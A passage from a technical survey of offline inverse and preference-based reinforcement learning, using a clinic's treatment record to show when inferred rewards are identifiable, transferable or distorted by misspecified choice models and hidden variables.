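To fix a scale, suppose that a recovery is worth 1 to the clinicians and a failure to recover is worth 0. Each treatment also has an immediate reward, which covers everything else about giving it, such as cost, effort and the patient's discomfort. Let $x$ be this reward for A, $y$ the reward for B, and $p$ the probability of recovery after B. Always choosing A is then optimal exactly when

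$$x - y \;\ge\; p - 0.6.$$

With $\delta=0.05$, PIRLO's interval for $p$ after four cases still runs from 0 to 1. The thousands of cases treated with A fix its recovery rate to within four percentage points. The table shows how PIRLO would classify five accounts of the clinicians' values, and how three additions to the record would change the verdicts:

- **Larger record:** ten times as many patients, of whom 40 received B and 8 of those recovered.
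- **Shortage:** the clinic runs out of A for a while and gives B to 96 more patients, so that 20 of 100 have now recovered after B.
- **Outside trial:** a large trial on similar patients finds that 20% recover after B.

| Immediate reward for B compared with A | Fits if | Original record | Larger record | Shortage | Outside trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 lower | any $p$ | supported | supported | supported | supported |
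| The same | $p \le 0.6$ | undecided | supported | supported | supported |
| 0.3 higher | $p \le 0.3$ | undecided | undecided | undecided | supported |
| 0.5 higher | $p \le 0.1$ | undecided | undecided | undecided | contradicted |
| 0.8 higher | no $p$ | contradicted | contradicted | contradicted | contradicted |

The larger record changes one verdict, and only because the visiting doctors occasionally used B. It adds 36 uses of B from 45,000 more patients, whereas the shortage provides 96 uses from 96 patients. The outside trial is needed to judge the third account, in which the clinicians would rather use B but avoid it because fewer patients recover.

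Saying that the record supports an account is a weak claim here, because after the trial it supports three accounts that contradict one another, and more data of the same kind can't distinguish between them.

The contradicted accounts are more informative, because they limit what the clinicians' true reward can be. After allowing for sampling error, the original record implies that the clinicians value B for its own sake at no more than 0.64 of a recovery. The trial lowers this limit to 0.44. If the trial had instead found that 90% of patients recover after B, the record would imply that the clinicians see a drawback in B worth at least 0.26 of a recovery.

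All of these figures depend on the assumption that a recovery is worth 1. A reward that ignores recovery and penalises B also fits the record in every column, so the record can't show that the clinicians care about recovery at all.

### Using the inferred reward elsewhere

Suppose another hospital improves treatment B so that 70% of patients recover, and wants to follow the first clinic's values. If B's immediate reward is 0.5 lower than A's, the hospital should keep using A. If the rewards are equal, or B's is 0.3 higher, it should switch to B. All three accounts still fit the old record after the trial, but they don't all lead to the same choice.

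Zhao and colleagues consider two versions of this problem in an appendix. In one, each environment has an expert, and they adopt Metelli and colleagues' assumption that any reward that fits the first expert also fits the second, though they add that this may hold only approximately in practice. The assumption fails in the clinic because, whichever treatment clinicians at the new hospital choose, at least one of the three accounts doesn't fit it.

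The other version has no second expert. It requires the old record to cover a good policy for the new environment, a condition they call weak transferability. With $p$ and $p'$ now denoting the transition probabilities of the old and new environments, a policy $\pi'$ is weakly transferable with constant $C$ if

$$\frac{d^{\,p',\pi'}_h(s,a)}{d^{\,p,\pi^b}_h(s,a)} \;\le\; C \quad \text{for every } s,\ a \text{ and } h.$$

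This is the usual visitation ratio, with $\pi^b$ as the behaviour policy, except that $\pi'$ acts in the new environment. On the order of $H^4|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|\,C\log\mathcal{N}/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories are then enough for the pessimistic algorithm, up to logarithmic factors and a lower-order term. If some nearly optimal policy in the new environment is weakly transferable, an agent that plans there with the estimated reward will do nearly as well as possible under the true reward for the same $V$ and $A$.

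A policy that gives B to everyone uses it 1,250 times as often as it appears in the record, so $C$ is 1,250. Without the four visiting-doctor cases, $C$ would be infinite and the guarantee would be vacuous. For a learner that can explore, Zhao and colleagues require only that some policy could have reached the relevant pairs in the old environment, but a fixed record contains data only from the policy that generated it.

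Even with good coverage, the guarantee doesn't determine which $V$ and $A$ are correct. An arbitrary choice of $V$ that was harmless in the first hospital can change which treatment should be used in the second.

### Choosing where to observe the expert

Observing the same clinicians at the second hospital would help, because if they switch to B when 70% of patients recover, B's immediate reward can't be 0.5 lower than A's. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that chooses the environment for each new demonstration. It assumes a softly optimal expert with a known temperature and a reward that is linear in known features. Demonstrations in an environment can reveal a component of the reward only if changing that component would change the expert's behaviour there, so they can't reveal rewards in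 unreachable states or shaping terms.

Their algorithm first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate. It then repeatedly picks the environment that should add the most information where the estimate is weakest. After the first phase, the bound on the worst loss across these environments shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations and doesn't depend on the number of environments. For any other environment, the bound has a second term that more demonstrations can't reduce. This term reflects the parts of the reward that matter there but none of the available environments reveals.

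In their simulations, each method learned from 100 demonstrations in sets of ten random environments and was then tested in 1,000 new ones. The table gives the worst loss in the new environments.

| Method | Training environments that differ unevenly | Training environments that all differ strongly |
|---|---|---|
| Infer a reward from one environment | 0.244 | 0.182 |
| Copy behaviour from one environment | 0.200 | 0.151 |
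| Infer a reward, cycling through all ten | 0.196 | 0.032 |
| Infer a reward, choosing actively from the start | 0.126 | 0.029 |

Inferring a reward from only one environment did worse than copying behaviour, even though the usual argument for inferring rewards is that they transfer to new environments. When all ten environments differed strongly, their variety mattered far more than actively choosing them. This is encouraging for existing records, because an analyst could pool data from hospitals that work under different conditions, as long as clinicians' values are the same in all of them. However, the simulated expert followed the assumed choice rule exactly, so the losses could be larger with real people.

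The researchers also used sets of 100 random mazes with three goals. Active choice needed 20 demonstrations to match cycling's results with 100. It often picked mazes in which walls cut off every goal, because an expert who moves at random there shows that it is indifferent between all the non-goal squares. Existing records of human behaviour are unlikely to include tasks in which no goal can be reached.

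### Records of stated preferences

Some records contain people's stated preferences between two trajectories instead of their actions. These comparisons can provide information that a record of actions lacks. For example, a clinician who compares "B, then recovery" with "A, then recovery" gives information about the treatments' immediate rewards, regardless of how often B works. The analyst still needs to know how often B works before recommending it.

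Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a pessimistic method for such data. They assume that the probability of preferring one trajectory rises with the difference in total reward, usually according to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$\Pr(\tau_1 \text{ preferred to } \tau_0) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(\tau_1)-r(\tau_0))}}.$$

The method finds the reward that best fits the comparisons and keeps every reward that fits nearly as well. It then scores each policy by its smallest advantage over a reference, usually the recorded trajectories, under any of these rewards, and picks the policy with the highest score. It needs a reference because comparisons reveal only differences in reward.

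If the true reward is in the model class and the transition probabilities are known, the learned policy falls short of any chosen target policy by at most about $C\kappa\sqrt{\log(\mathcal{N}/\delta)/N}$ after $N$ comparisons, where $\mathcal{N}$ measures the size of that class. The coefficient $C$ measures how large a candidate reward's error in comparing the target with the reference can be, relative to its typical error on the recorded comparisons. When the target is the reference, $C$ is zero, so the learned policy is very likely to do at least as well as the recorded trajectories do on average.

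The factor $\kappa$ grows when some trajectories are much better than others. People comparing two very unequal trajectories almost always choose the better one, so their choices give little information about how much better it is. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raising the largest possible total reward from 1 to 5 multiplies the bound on the number of comparisons by about 870.

Coverage of individual actions may not be enough to find a good policy. Suppose a course of treatment has two visits, and a survey only compares A at both visits with B at both visits. Each treatment appears at each visit half the time, but if patients are evenly split, the analyst can't tell whether they prefer A first and B second, or the reverse. Zhan and colleagues prove more generally that even when rewards attach to single steps, good coverage of each step doesn't guarantee a good policy, however many comparisons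 there are. In the worst case, the data must cover whole trajectories, and a coverage ratio of $C$ at each step can become $C^H$ over $H$ steps.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, nevertheless obtain a guarantee from coverage of single steps. The two results are consistent because Ren and Xie assume that both trajectories in each pair come independently from one policy whose choices depend only on the current state. In the survey, this would produce mixed courses such as A then B, and comparing these with the others would separate the two visits. On the order of $H^4C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, times constants from the choice model, are then enough, where $C$ is now the worst-case coefficient of the best policy.

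Many records contain only a final outcome. Ren and Xie show that if this outcome is a noisy measure of the total reward, the learner needs about $H$ times as many trajectories as it would with a reward recorded at every step, where $H$ is the number of steps in a trajectory. If the outcome shows only whether every step succeeded, the number of trajectories needed can grow exponentially with $H$. In their hard example with 20 steps, a learner needs at least 262,144 trajectories to bring its expected loss below one eighth.

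### When the choice model is wrong

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that a misspecified Bradley–Terry model converges to the best available fit, weighting each pair of options by how often people compared it. The fitted scores can therefore depend on which pairs people were asked to compare. Suppose people choose $a$ over $b$, $b$ over $c$, and $c$ over $a$, each three times out of four. If all three pairs are compared equally often, the fitted scores are equal. If $a$ and $c$ are never compared with each other, the model predicts odds of 9 to 1 in favour of $a$ over $c$, when the true odds are 3 to 1 in favour of $c$.

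They propose measuring coverage by connectivity, which is low when two candidate rewards differ greatly on the options of interest but predict nearly the same answers to the recorded comparisons. Connectivity is zero in the two-visit survey. They also computed it for four datasets of preferences between AI responses. They trained a reward model on 10,000 comparisons from each dataset and tested all four models on UltraFeedback, a general-purpose dataset.

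| Training data | Average margin between rewards | Connectivity to the test data (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP beat the two datasets that focus on safety despite its smaller margins, which suggests that coverage matters. Four datasets are too few to establish the relationship, though, and PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF despite its much lower connectivity. Another reward model supplied the test labels, so the accuracy figures don't directly measure agreement with people.

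Kim, Zhang and colleagues avoid a choice model by keeping every reward that agrees with all the recorded comparisons up to a chosen tolerance. Their theorem limits how often such a reward violates the tolerance on new pairs drawn in the same way. With 1,000 comparisons and $\delta=0.05$, the limit is 3.9%. But this limit can hold only for a reward fixed before seeing the data. With a million unrelated trajectories, for example, 1,000 comparisons involve at most 2,000 of them, so a reward can satisfy every comparison and still rank the rest backwards.

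In their simulations, this method improved faster as data increased than a pessimistic likelihood method that assumed the Bradley–Terry model. The simulated evaluators always chose the better trajectory, which violates that model and suits a method that assumes consistent answers.

Comparisons can also complement a record of actions. In *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a learner uses fixed demonstrations to build a set of policies that very probably contains the expert's. The set's radius shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ demonstrations. The learner then searches within the set by asking for comparisons. Similarly, the clinic could ask its clinicians a few questions about B instead of waiting for another shortage.

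### What the person saw

All these methods assume that the recorded state contains whatever the person's choice depended on. The highway test showed that coarse coding can make steady drivers look erratic, and leaving out a relevant variable can also distort the inferred values. Suppose the clinicians care only about recovery and can see which patients are frail, but the record doesn't include frailty. Among robust patients, 70% recover after A and 50% after B. Among frail patients, 10% recover after A and 30% after B. The clinicians correctly give A to the robust patients and B to the frail ones.

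The record then shows clinicians using both treatments in what looks like the same state, with recovery rates of 70% after A and 30% after B. If the analyst assumes that the clinicians choose optimally, the two treatments must be equally good overall, so B's immediate reward must be 0.4 higher than A's. An agent that planned with this reward and could see frailty would give B to everyone. More data would only make the 0.4 estimate more precise.

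### Whose reward it is

The theorems also assume that one reward explains the whole record. If half the clinicians prefer A and half prefer B, treating them as one expert leaves only rewards under which A and B are equally good. The same happens if one clinician's values change halfway through. Lazzati and colleagues avoided the first problem in the highway test by analysing each driver separately, but each analysis then had less data.

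Grouping similar people is a compromise, but the groups must be inferred from the same incomplete data. *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation* (2025) studies this problem for fixed records of comparisons. Earlier clustering methods typically assumed that each person's data give balanced information about every aspect of their preferences, which the paper describes as unrealistic for comparisons. Two clinicians who have never faced the same kind of decision may look alike only because the record cannot show how they differ.

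### How far the person errs

Allowing for mistakes requires a limit on their size, and that limit affects which accounts the data contradict. After the outside trial, the account in which B's immediate reward is 0.5 higher than A's is contradicted because the clinicians would lose 0.1 per patient under it. An analyst who allows a loss of that size cannot rule it out. Villin and colleagues assume that they know the expert's temperature, which describes how random the expert's choices are. They show that if the assumed temperature is wrong, their guarantees gain an extra error proportional to the expert's loss. But Skalse and Abate show that a small mistake in the model of behaviour can cause a large error in the inferred reward.

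Repeating the same case would show how consistent the clinicians are, but they could be consistently wrong, for example by always underestimating how well treatment B works. The record alone can't set a limit on the clinicians' loss, because calculating that loss requires the reward the analyst is trying to infer.
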